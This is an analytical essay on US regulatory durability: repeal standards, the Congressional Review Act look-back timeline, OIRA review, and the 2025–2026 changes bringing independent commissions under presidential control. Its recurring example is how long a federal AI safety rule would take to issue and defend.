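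In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency repealing a rule must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice, just as it must when adopting one. The Carter administration had issued a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Reagan's road safety agency repealed it in 1981, reasoning that carmakers would mostly choose the belts and drivers would detach them. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

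*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. After years of tolerating isolated swear words, the Federal Communications Commission had decided that a single one could violate its indecency rules. The Court upheld the change. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing course, stay within the statute and have good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation when the new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

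The Court applied these principles to immigration in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, an Obama program that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The Trump administration moved to end the program in 2017, arguing that it was illegal. The Court held, five to four, that the department could end DACA but had not properly explained its decision. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the work permits, or weighed how people had come to rely on the program. The Court refused to consider further reasons the department gave nine months later. DACA was still running when Trump left office in 2021.

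The duty to explain a reversal also applies to policies that aren't formal rules, such as DACA, which began as a memorandum and never went through notice and comment. In a more recent example, from June 2026, a federal judge in Washington threw out a tax notice that made it harder for wind and solar projects to claim credits (Kollar-Kotelly, 2026). The government had not adequately considered developers' reliance on the earlier policy or explained the change, according to Law360's *DC Judge Undoes IRS Wind, Solar Tax Credit Limitations*.

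A patient administration can still undo a rule. The agency in *State Farm* could have tried again with better reasons, and after *Fox* it would not have needed to show that the country was safer without the rule. Agencies mostly fail the test by rushing, which is common. Davis Noll and Revesz cite a success rate of only 23% for the first Trump administration's regulatory policies in court.

A good factual record makes the test harder to pass, since an agency that repeals a rule has to deal with its own earlier findings. (Whether OIRA's review helps to build such a record is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

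### The 2025 attempt to skip public comment

In April 2025 Trump tried to shorten the repeal process. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* told agencies to find rules that conflict with ten Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal those that are unlawful on their face without asking for comments. The memorandum relied on the good cause exception, which applies when public comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The White House argued that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law leaves no choice. The memorandum also reversed the usual burden at OIRA by requiring an agency that had marked a rule as suspect but decided to keep it to send OIRA a one-page explanation.

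Two posts on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, disagree about the plan. One argues that recent Supreme Court decisions give it a fair chance in court. The other replies that an agency can't skip comment simply because it believes a rule conflicts with the best reading of a statute. The reply seems stronger where a rule's lawfulness is in dispute, because comments might show that the agency has misread the law. If a court has already struck down the rule itself, commenters have nothing left to dispute.

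Precedent also favors the critics. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) show in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that courts have treated the good cause exception as essentially an emergency procedure. The government's own 1947 manual gives the example of an aviation agency that learns from a crash investigation that it must change a safety rule immediately. An agency regulating AI could make the same argument for an urgent new rule after a serious accident, and it would have a stronger case than an agency using the exception to repeal a rule.

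Agencies seem to have noticed the risk. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*, a review of the first year, found that they seldom used the shortcut and put many of their most significant repeals through the normal process. They were just as cautious about another April 2025 order, which told 11 agencies to attach expiry dates to much of their existing regulation. Only two had issued rules in response, mostly for obsolete or little-used provisions.

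Agencies did skip comment in other ways. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, found that about 31% of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no notice and comment. The law exempts many routine rules, and the figure means little without a comparison with earlier years. The practice also predates 2025. GAO counted 128 major rules that agencies issued without first publishing a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, 55 of them connected with the pandemic.

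Courts ruled against two shortcuts in 2026, though neither decision depended on the memorandum's theory. A judge in Washington struck down much of an immigration rule that the Justice Department had put into effect before taking comments. The department, which had called the rule a matter of internal procedure and foreign affairs, has appealed. In August, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against Biden's Energy Department, which had set standards for stoves through a "direct final rule". This form is meant for changes so minor that nobody will object, but several states objected to the standards.

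A shortcut can still benefit an administration that later loses in court, because the change takes effect while the case is pending. Losing may also come to have less effect. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down a rule for everyone. If they may not, a group that defeats an unlawful repeal of a safety rule might win relief only for itself, even though the rule was meant to protect people who never sued.

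### How much of a term is safe?

Davis Noll and Revesz argue that these tools have shortened the time a President has to issue lasting rules. When the Congressional Review Act was the main threat, a rule issued in the first three and a half years of a term was fairly safe. Now a new administration can also pause lawsuits, which may run for two years, and postpone any requirement that has not yet taken effect. They therefore estimate the safe period at about two years and conclude that a lasting major policy normally needs a two-term President.

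Few major rules would be issued, litigated and fully in effect within one presidential term. If an agency started an AI rule on inauguration day and took the 2015 average of 3.4 years, it would issue the rule in June of the next presidential election year. That would be about two months before the Congressional Review Act cutoff, if the cutoff fell in mid-August again. But any lawsuit over the rule would probably still be pending the following January, and some of the rule's deadlines would not yet have arrived.

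Masur, a law professor at the University of Chicago, calls the result "regulatory oscillation". In this account, environmental rules grew steadily stricter for 28 years after Reagan, then Trump reversed many of them and Biden promised to restore them. Masur expects rules to tighten and loosen in cycles of four, eight or twelve years. The mercury limits that Whitehouse tried to save in 2026 fit this pattern. Obama's EPA imposed strict limits, Trump's weakened the policy, Biden's tightened it and Trump's loosened it again.

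Most rules never go through anything like this. Two studies counted how often new Presidents postponed their predecessors' rules. Brookings looked at rules from the predecessor's last year. The George Washington University study, *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century* (Febrizio and Liu, 2021), searched for postponements in roughly the first 100 days and compared them with the number of midnight rules, counted from the election to the inauguration.

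| New President | Last-year rules delayed (Brookings) | Postponements in first 100 days | Postponements per 100 midnight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 44 of 308 (14%) | 87 | 9.1 |
| Obama | 9 of 418 (2%) | 27 | 3.1 |
| Trump (first term) | 33 of 470 (7%) | 107 | 12.7 |
| Biden | not covered | 43 | 5.6 |

Republican administrations postponed rules more than Democratic ones in both studies. In the second study, Trump postponed more than Bush only because of a single notice that delayed 30 EPA rules at once. Neither study shows how many of the postponed rules eventually changed, and some delays had administrative reasons, such as an agency not yet having a confirmed head.

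The Brookings totals are too high to cover only economically significant rules, which is how Brookings describes them. It lists 308 rules from Clinton's last year, or about 25 a month, while OIRA was reviewing only 6 to 11 economically significant drafts a month, including proposals. The list probably contains many cheaper rules, and the most expensive ones may have fared worse than the averages.

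Congress cancels fewer rules still. Even if all 14 Obama rules that Congress cancelled in 2017 were on the Brookings list, and none was among the 33, Trump and Congress together targeted only 10% of the list in the first year. Revesz, who is defending his own record at OIRA, calculates in The Regulatory Review that Congress cancelled just two of more than 100 major rules from the 2024 look-back period, excluding those with court-ordered deadlines. These counts omit later repeals and rules that agencies quietly stopped enforcing, so the share that a new administration eventually targets must be higher, but nobody has measured it.

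The risk also varies widely with a rule's timing and subject. Trump delayed 26 of the 130 rules (20%) on the Brookings list that came out after December 1, 2016, but only 7 of the 340 (2%) from earlier that year. Of the 22 actions that Congress cancelled in 2025, 18 were environmental. An AI rule that both parties accepted and that came out well before the end of a term would probably face a risk closer to 2%, while a disputed one from the last weeks could easily face a risk above 20%.

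## Does passing review help a rule survive?

Passing review probably helps a rule a little in court, but nobody has shown that reviewed rules last longer overall. The economic analysis that an agency prepares for OIRA can strengthen its case in a lawsuit and make a later repeal harder to justify. But review also takes time, and a President has little to spare. At the usual pace, an agency would have had to start work on an AI rule by about June 2025 to finish early enough that the new Congress in January 2029 could not quickly overturn it.

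### Why review could work either way

Review can help a rule last by catching mistakes before opponents can challenge them in court, settling disputes between departments, and softening requirements that companies would fight. Agreement between departments helps less after a new President takes office and appoints new people to run them.

On the other hand, review takes months of a President's term, and the next President can use OIRA to push repeals through. New Presidents tend to take office with a list of rules to reconsider. On Biden's first day, the White House told agencies to review more than a hundred Trump-era environmental rules, as Davis Noll and Revesz describe.

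Review may protect a rule best when somebody tries to repeal it. Because OIRA expects agencies to estimate benefits, an administration that repeals a rule has to explain why it is giving up benefits the government has already estimated. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, found that the first Trump administration often failed to do this adequately. Several of the Obama rules it targeted had official benefit estimates far above their costs, and courts ruled against agencies that ignored the benefits they were giving up. In 2017, for example, a federal court in California rejected the Bureau of Land Management's postponement of some compliance dates because the bureau had not considered both the costs and the benefits of waiting.

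An AI rule would get less of this protection if its agency relied on break-even analysis. The files would contain a judgment that the rule was plausibly worth its cost, but no official estimate of lives or dollars saved. A new administration would still need reasons to disagree, but it would not have to rebut a specific estimate.

### How judges treat the economics

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have let shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The court found the cost-benefit analysis defective. The commission did not have to send its rules to OIRA at the time, so the case does not show whether review would have saved this one.

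An older case makes that less convincing. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's rule on asbestos products on the same grounds, even though the EPA had to submit its rules for review. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, Masur and Posner say that nearly every scholar who has written about the two decisions has condemned them. Masur and Posner defend both courts and argue that the agencies' analyses were seriously defective. If they are right about asbestos, review did not fix the defects in the EPA's analysis.

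Judges vary considerably in how closely they examine an agency's benefit-cost analysis. Cecot and Viscusi (2015), in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, examined 38 decisions. They cite one court's warning that "a serious flaw undermining that analysis can render the rule unreasonable," and another's reluctance to throw out a complex rule over a single wrong figure. They concluded that judges often follow the statute's guidance and are inconsistent when it gives none.

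In *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Bull and Ellig (2019) used 33 appeals court opinions from thirty years to study how a statute's wording affects judicial review. Courts examined an agency's economic analysis much more closely when the statute listed the costs and benefits to consider, or required a particular choice such as the least restrictive option. When a statute only told the agency to "consider" costs or to adopt something "feasible," some courts were just as strict and others accepted almost anything. Court review of an AI rule that rested on an old, broadly worded statute would probably be similarly unpredictable.

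Bull and Ellig also studied how agencies respond, using the Mercatus Center's quality scores for the analyses behind 130 expensive rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Agencies analyzed most thoroughly the factors that their statutes required them to consider. They also analyzed costs and benefits more thoroughly if a court had previously examined their economic analysis in a similar case. All 130 rules were subject to OIRA review, so review alone did not bring the analyses up to a common standard. Bull and Ellig think the threat of a lawsuit is a large part of what motivates agencies to do better analysis. The scores measure the quality of the analysis, not whether the rule survived.

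Carrigan, Ellig and Xie's *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* describes the conventional view among economists and senior officials that good analysis helps a rule survive, particularly if the agency explains how it used the analysis. But drawing attention to the economic analysis may also give opponents more to attack. An agency regulating AI would have to weigh this risk carefully, since its estimates of rare disasters would be easy to dispute.

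### The first Trump administration's losses

The first Trump administration did very badly in court, even though its significant rules and repeals had to go through OIRA. Earlier studies had found that agencies win about 70% of such cases. Davis Noll, then litigation director at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, counted the outcomes up to January 20, 2021:

| Cases counted | Government wins | Win rate |
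|---|---|---|
| All cases | 65 of 278 | 23% |
| All except actions withdrawn after a lawsuit | not given | 26% |
| Deregulatory actions only | 13 of 79 | 16% |
| Immigration only | 5 of 48 | 10% |

Unlike earlier studies, the tally counts a withdrawal after a lawsuit as a loss, but the second row shows that this makes little difference. It leaves out independent agencies, rules that Congress cancelled, and cases that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law. It can count the same policy twice if two courts ruled on it.

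Counts of this kind are disputed, and the EPA published its own list showing a much better record. In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers*, one skeptic of the EPA's list suspected that environmentalists also choose cases that suit them. But the choice of cases can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 23% and 70%.

These losses show that OIRA's approval does not guarantee a rule's survival, but they are weaker evidence that review does nothing. The tally mixes full repeals with delays, guidance and memoranda, and Davis Noll does not separate the actions that OIRA reviewed from the rest. In the largest group of losses, agencies had exceeded their statutory powers, and in others they had skipped public comment. Better economic analysis would not have prevented either kind of loss. OIRA also works for the President who wants the repeal,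 so it has little reason to delay a weak one.

Timing also distorts the tally. Many early cases concerned hasty attempts to delay rules, while the big rollbacks came only in 2020, as Davis Noll told E&E News after the election. Courts had not ruled on most of those rollbacks when Trump left office, and Biden's lawyers then dropped appeals or asked for pauses. The tally is therefore weakest as evidence about large, fully analyzed repeals, where OIRA's review should have made the most difference.

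Major rules, roughly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more, give a better idea of how reviewed rules fare. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Most never faced a lawsuit, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), but the government's win rate has generally fallen since the Clinton administration. In preliminary figures up to December 2023, opponents had challenged 20.1% of Biden's major rules, and the government had won 40.7% of the time.

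OIRA reviewed the executive agencies' major rules throughout this period, so the presence of review can't explain the decline. Opponents have become better at choosing their judges. Revesz (2025) notes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* that they initially filed more than a quarter of the challenges to Biden's major rules in the four federal district courts in Texas.

Which judges hear a case also matters. Above the Law's *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026) reports that by March 2026, the second Trump administration had won 41% of its district court cases and 45% of its appeals, but 84% of its Supreme Court cases. These figures cover disputes of every kind, so they aren't comparable with Davis Noll's. The article also cites an advocacy group's finding that Trump-appointed judges ruled for the administration far more often than other Republican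 appointees did.

### Counting back from January 2029

If the White House changes party on January 20, 2029, and the new President's party also controls Congress, an AI rule would be safe from quick cancellation only if it had reached Congress before the look-back period began. It would be safer still if an appeals court had already upheld it.

The table works backward from each goal. Most of the durations come from Revesz's December 2025 article in the NYU Law Review: at least two years to publish a proposal, at least another year to publish the final rule, and a median of about fourteen months from publication to a decision by the appeals court in Washington.

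| Step | Latest date to escape cancellation | Latest date to get an appeals ruling too |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule reaches Congress | August 1, 2028 | well before August 2028 |
| Agency publishes the final rule | May to July 2028 | November 20, 2027 |
| OIRA clears the final rule | May 1, 2028 | November 6, 2027 |
| Agency sends OIRA the final rule (90 days) | February 1, 2028 | August 8, 2027 |
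| Public comments close (six months to answer them) | August 1, 2027 | February 8, 2027 |
| Agency publishes the proposal (60 days for comment) | June 2, 2027 | December 10, 2026 |
| OIRA clears the proposal | May 19, 2027 | November 26, 2026 |
| Agency sends OIRA the proposal (90 days) | February 18, 2027 | August 28, 2026 |
| Agency starts work | June 2025 | December 2024 |

The six months for answering comments and the August 1 cutoff are assumptions. Allowing six months keeps the gap between proposal and final rule at about a year. The cutoff is based on 2024, when the Congressional Research Service predicted August 1 and the period actually began on August 16. Congress could cancel meeting days in 2028, which would move the cutoff into July.

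On this schedule, an agency that wants to avoid cancellation has until mid-February 2027 to send OIRA a finished proposal. That is about eleven weeks from now, in early December 2026, so only a draft that is nearly ready will make it. The agency would have until September 20, 2027, just over nine months from now, if both reviews took 45 days, it answered comments in four months, and publication and delivery to Congress took one month.

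An agency working at a normal pace can't meet the second goal within one presidential term. The proposal takes two years, the final rule another year and the court case fourteen months. That adds up to 50 months, and a term has 48. An agency would have had to start on the rule before Trump took office.

OIRA's two reviews account for about six months of this time. Without them, the latest start for escaping cancellation would move from June 2025 to about the end of that year. Review therefore tightens an already tight schedule, but drafting takes much longer. However, a two-year hold at OIRA could by itself push a rule into the next presidency. Repeals can move faster, because the 28-day review limit for many deregulatory actions would save about four months over two reviews.

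### How agencies have adapted

Revesz, who ran OIRA at the time, shows that the office can also speed rules up. The Biden administration aimed to finish its priority rules by the end of April 2024, well before the look-back period. OIRA persuaded agencies to bring forward some of their target dates and then followed the rules through publication. The difference from earlier administrations is large:

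| Last year of term | Final rules cleared January–April | Cleared May–September | Cleared October–January 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2008 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Obama, 2016 | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Trump, 2020 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Biden, 2024 | 52% | 17% | 31% |

OIRA cleared 81 significant final rules in April 2024 and four in May. The busiest comparable April, in 2008, had 26.

After clearance, a rule still has to be published in the Federal Register, and it has to reach both houses of Congress before it is safe from the look-back. The EPA finished a methane rule in December 2023, but it did not appear in the Federal Register until March 2024. OIRA sped up these steps as well. The Federal Register published all 81 of the April rules by May 20, and Congress had them all by August 2, two weeks before the cutoff.

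Finishing early saved the priority rules from cancellation but did not get them through the courts. The appeals court in Washington and the Supreme Court both refused to block the EPA's carbon limits for power stations while a lawsuit against them continued. The appeals court heard the case in December 2024 but had not decided it when Biden left office, and then paused it at the Trump administration's request. By March 2025 the EPA had announced plans to repeal much of Biden's environmental program. Revesz concludes that a President who wants to defend such rules in court until the lawsuits end has to issue them in the third year of the term, and suggests that incoming administrations choose their priorities before taking office.

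After an election defeat, an outgoing administration can try to put a rule into effect before the inauguration, because agencies must seek public comment before postponing a rule that is already in effect. The new administration can still repeal the rule. Expensive rules normally have to wait 60 days after publication and others 30, but an agency with good cause can skip the wait. The Commerce Department's rule on AI-related exports, published in January 2025, took effect at once.

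Agencies have also tried to limit the damage from losing in court. A rule is "severable" if part of it can stay in force after a court strikes down another part. From 2001 to 2022, an average of 26 proposed and final rules a year mentioned severability. The number rose to 147 in 2023 and 327 in 2024. Revesz thinks Supreme Court decisions in 2022 and 2023 alarmed agencies.

Severability could matter a lot for AI rules. A court might strike down a rule's testing requirement because the agency had no power to impose it, but leave the rule's incident reporting requirement in place. The agency would have to explain in advance how the reporting could work without the tests, and just stating that the parts are separate may not be enough. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington struck down part of a stock market data plan and refused to keep the rest, because the remaining provisions would have required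 both a two-thirds vote and a simple majority for the same decision.

Agencies now also write more about how they have used the same powers before. This helps them answer the charge that they have discovered a vast new power in an old statute, a charge opponents would very likely bring against an AI rule. Revesz's counts are good evidence that agencies changed their behavior, but they don't show how many more rules will survive because of it.

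### The cost of changing course, and repeals that AI drafts

An essay in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Impact Assessment in the Age of Partisan Volatility* proposes using OIRA to slow these reversals. OIRA would make agencies count the cost of reversing a recent policy, including the money companies have already spent on compliance and their uncertainty about what comes next. The essay argues that it is sometimes better to keep a policy than to change it again, even if adopting it was a mistake.

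Counting the expected cost of a later reversal when weighing repeal is sensible, but it would do little to protect an AI testing rule, whose costs mostly recur. Suppose that repeal saves developers $500 million a year, and that there is an even chance the next President restores the rule four years later. Developers save $2 billion in the meantime. Leaving aside discounting and the safety benefits, the expected cost of the reversal would exceed that saving only if rebuilding their testing programs cost more than $4 billion.

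The proposal would also make it harder to tighten a rule that turned out to be too weak. The requirement would probably be weakest when a President wants to reverse a rule, which is when it is most needed, because OIRA would be imposing it on that President's behalf.

Agencies' use of AI could also affect how long repeals last. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make the Trump administration's decisions harder to explain and defend. This is a legal risk because courts expect an agency to give its own reasons for acting. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census, after finding that its stated reason was contrived. If officials decide on a repeal and then have a model write the justification, opponents could argue that this reason is contrived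 too.

But AI could also make repeals stronger. Many of the repeals and delays that failed after 2017 were rushed, and a model could help an agency answer every comment and address the evidence behind the old rule much faster. How well such a repeal holds up will probably depend on whether officials check the model's work and can explain the decision as their own. The same tools could help an agency write a new AI safety rule before the 2028 cutoff.

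### The missing comparison

No study seems to have directly compared how long reviewed and unreviewed rules last. Research on courts covers only challenged rules, and research on transitions mostly counts a new President's actions in the first months.

To compare reviewed and unreviewed rules properly, researchers would follow final rules from, say, 1996 to 2024, when OIRA reviewed the significant rules of executive departments but not those of independent commissions. They would record when each rule took effect and when, if ever, it lost a main requirement through repeal, cancellation, a court ruling or a long postponement. They could then compare the share of each group still intact after four, eight and twelve years, matching rules by subject, cost, the President's party and the point in the term. Rules that agencies quietly stopped enforcing would be the hardest to find.

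Even a careful version of this comparison could mislead, because OIRA concentrates on important and disputed rules, which attract more challenges. Reviewed rules might therefore not last as long, even if review helped them. Commissioners also serve staggered terms, which may slow reversals whether or not OIRA reviews the rules. A better test would compare similar rules from the same agency, some that OIRA reviewed and some that it let through as nonsignificant. The February 2025 order that brought commissions under review also allows a comparison of each commission's rules before and after the order. But the later rules have not yet faced a change of President, so that comparison can't provide much evidence about durability until after January 2029.

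## What changed when independent regulators came under review?

Since April 2025, regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have had to send their significant draft rules to OIRA. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, which very likely applies to most other commissions too. Based on the figures so far, OIRA's reviews add between a few weeks and a few months to the time it takes to issue a rule. The power to dismiss commissioners probably matters more for how long rules last, because a new President no longer has to wait for vacancies to take control of a commission, but repealing a finished rule still takes a full rulemaking.

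### Why the commissions were exempt

An independent regulator typically has a board of several members who serve fixed, overlapping terms. Congress usually let the President dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. When Reagan introduced OIRA's reviews in 1981, he exempted every agency that a paperwork statute defined as an independent regulator. The current definition lists nineteen, among them the SEC, the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the main bank regulators. It still includes the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished in 1995.

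Reagan exempted independent regulators from review, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had told the White House that including them would be lawful. The administration cited "policy reasons". The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Issues New CRA Guidance, Potentially Changing Relationship with Independent Agencies* describes the decision as widely understood to show respect for Congress's choice to make these agencies independent. Clinton's advisers also thought full review would be lawful, but Clinton asked the agencies only for annual plans of their upcoming rules.

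The first Trump administration returned to the question, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2019) gave the same answer at length. The office reasoned that the Constitution makes the President responsible for the execution of the laws, and that commissions execute laws. A statute that lets the President dismiss a commissioner for inefficiency or neglect implies that the President may check the commissioner's work, so it does not forbid review. Review also leaves the decision with the commission, since OIRA has no formal veto. The office therefore called the process mandatory but "consultative".

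That last step is the easiest to doubt, because agencies very rarely publish a rule that OIRA has returned. It still matters because the office was trying to show that review was lawful even if Congress could shield commissioners from dismissal. The administration did not release the opinion until the last day of 2020, as American Action Forum noted, and Biden, who took office three weeks later, did not use it.

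### What the 2025 order requires

Trump ended independent regulators' exemption from review on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). OMB issued instructions in memorandum M-25-24 on April 17, and Clark gave the agencies until April 21 to comply in full. They now follow the same steps as cabinet departments for both rules and guidance. The ten-for-one order also applies to them unless a statute provides otherwise.

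Review is only one of the order's controls. OMB's director sets performance standards for the agencies' leaders and can adjust the agencies' spending to suit the President's priorities, including by blocking funds for a particular activity where the law allows. The chairs must consult regularly with OMB and two White House policy councils, and OMB must clear their strategic plans. Each agency must also create a White House liaison post, filled by a political appointee.

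The order also makes the President's and the Attorney General's readings of the law binding on every executive branch employee. Suppose the SEC's lawyers believe an existing statute lets the commission make brokers test their trading algorithms, and the Attorney General disagrees. The SEC could not take its lawyers' position in a rule, in guidance or in court without permission. The next Attorney General could reverse the reading for all agencies at once. But judges interpret statutes for themselves, so a new official reading would not by itself make a repeal lawful.

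These extra controls go well beyond what the Office of Legal Counsel defended in 2019. A binding legal interpretation or a block on spending is hard to describe as consultation.

The order exempts only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, such as its decisions on interest rates. OIRA does review the Federal Reserve's rules for banks, so a draft rule on how banks should check their AI models would go to OIRA.

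### When do commissioners vote?

A cabinet secretary can accept OIRA's edits with a signature, but a commission acts by majority vote. Under Clark's instructions, commissioners may vote before sending a draft to OIRA but don't have to, as long as the draft represents the views of the agency as a whole. The decisive vote comes after the review, when the commissioners should adopt all the resulting changes together. The text they publish must be the one OIRA cleared, and if they change its substance, they have to send it back.

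Suppose three of the SEC's five commissioners support a draft that makes investment firms report software failures within two days, and OIRA gets the deadline extended to ten days. The three can accept the new text, vote it down, or restore the two-day deadline and return to OIRA. In the meantime, they can't tell the public what was in the original. Clark instructed commissioners to limit their statements to the step they had voted on, and told commissions that used to release drafts early to stop unless a statute requires it. Once the rule is published, anyone can ask OIRA for the draft the agency first submitted.

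This secrecy complicates the claim that review makes commissions more accountable. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 generally requires commissioners to deliberate in public when enough of them meet to make a decision. Clark, following the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that talks between OIRA and a commission's staff or chair normally don't count as such a meeting. Clark also expects other departments to raise objections through OIRA instead of filing public comments. Voters may find it easier to hold the President responsible for the outcome but harder to learn who asked for each change.

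### How long the reviews take

The early reviews were quick. A former head of OIRA who now advises companies reported that in the first six months, reviews of drafts from independent agencies other than the CFPB averaged 17 days, and none took more than 29. OIRA's average for all agencies in 2025 was 78 days.

These figures are encouraging for the agencies, but they aren't a good guide to how OIRA would treat a new restriction the White House disliked. By the start of the period, Trump had chosen new leaders for agencies such as the FTC. The SEC's actions that fiscal year were all deregulatory. The average also leaves out any informal review or drafts still waiting at the end of the six months.

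The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank, later put the average OIRA review of nuclear rules at 70 days, about four times the earlier figure. Its fact sheet, launched in May and updated in June, tracks how OIRA affects the rules' timetable (McGuire 2026). Nuclear rules are long and technical, so other commissions may wait less.

A rule that goes through OIRA review twice would spend about five weeks there at the early average and more than four and a half months at the nuclear average. The difference could matter to a commission trying to finish a rule before the Congressional Review Act's cutoff.

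Supporters hope that the commissions will get better analysis in return. According to Febrizio, Pérez and Xie, Revesz argued during Trump's first term that some financial regulators faced court challenges because they lacked expertise in regulatory analysis, and that OIRA could supply it. The SEC's defeat in the *Business Roundtable* case makes this plausible. But 17 days is not long to repair a weak economic analysis, so any improvement in the commissions' work must have come mostly before submission. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of their analysis before and after they came under review yet.

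### The two rulings of June 29, 2026

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

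In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name. The majority considered all of this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President, and concluded that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it.

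The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of these commissions at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted "chaos" in her dissent and, the ABA Journal reported, warned that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise.

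On the same day, five justices reached a different result for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an accusation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court majority kept Cook in office while the lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It also held that the governors' protection from dismissal is constitutional. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the first national banks, of 1791 and 1816, which were free of presidential control. Trump may try again with a proper procedure, and the Court hasn't decided whether the accusation would justify dismissal.

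Critics on both sides found the two decisions hard to reconcile. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that makes monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

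The regulators now stand as follows:

| Regulator | Must it send significant drafts to OIRA? | Can the President dismiss its leaders at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments | Yes, since 1981 | Yes |
| FTC | Yes, since April 2025 | Yes |
| SEC, Federal Communications Commission and similar bodies | Yes, since April 2025 | Very probably |
| Federal Reserve, regulating banks | Yes, since April 2025 | No |
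| Federal Reserve, setting monetary policy | No | No |

Neither lawsuit was about OIRA review, which is a separate power from dismissal. The President has been able to dismiss the CFPB's director at will since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, but the bureau did not have to send its rules to OIRA until 2025. Still, *Slaughter* makes review much harder to challenge. If writing rules is executive power that the President must control, a commission can hardly argue that its independence bars the President's staff from reading its drafts. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a President may also dictate a rule's text. Statutes still give commissioners the power to issue rules, so a President who wants a different rule may have to find commissioners who will vote for it.

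In 2019, after OMB issued a memorandum telling independent agencies to submit their rules under the Congressional Review Act, the Cato Institute asked what OIRA could do if an agency bypassed it. The President can now dismiss the commissioners if the FTC does so, but the answer for the Federal Reserve remains unclear. Its governors are still protected from dismissal when they regulate banks, and the government conceded in *Cook* that a policy disagreement is not enough to dismiss one. If they published a bank rule that OIRA had returned, the President would have to argue that ignoring the order was misconduct and not just disagreement. OMB's power over spending would probably not help much either, since Congress does not control the Federal Reserve's budget.

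The Federal Reserve is still an unpromising place for an independent AI regulator. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy. Supervising AI developers would almost certainly be such a power.

The exception may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, an analysis by political scientists, argues that the ruling only partially protects the Federal Reserve, which remains exposed to presidential threats and demands.

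### Will commissions now change policy faster?

Independent regulators under review will change direction faster after a new president takes office, though the old system was quicker than people tend to assume. In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on his first day, and the old one resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving the commission evenly split until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Trump would probably have had a majority within months without dismissing anybody.

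The delay could be much longer if nobody resigned. With five members serving seven-year terms, one term ends about every seventeen months. The first seats to open might belong to the President's own party, so a new President could wait from a few weeks to about four years for a majority. Under *Slaughter*, the President can remove opponents within a day, but the Senate still has to confirm their successors.

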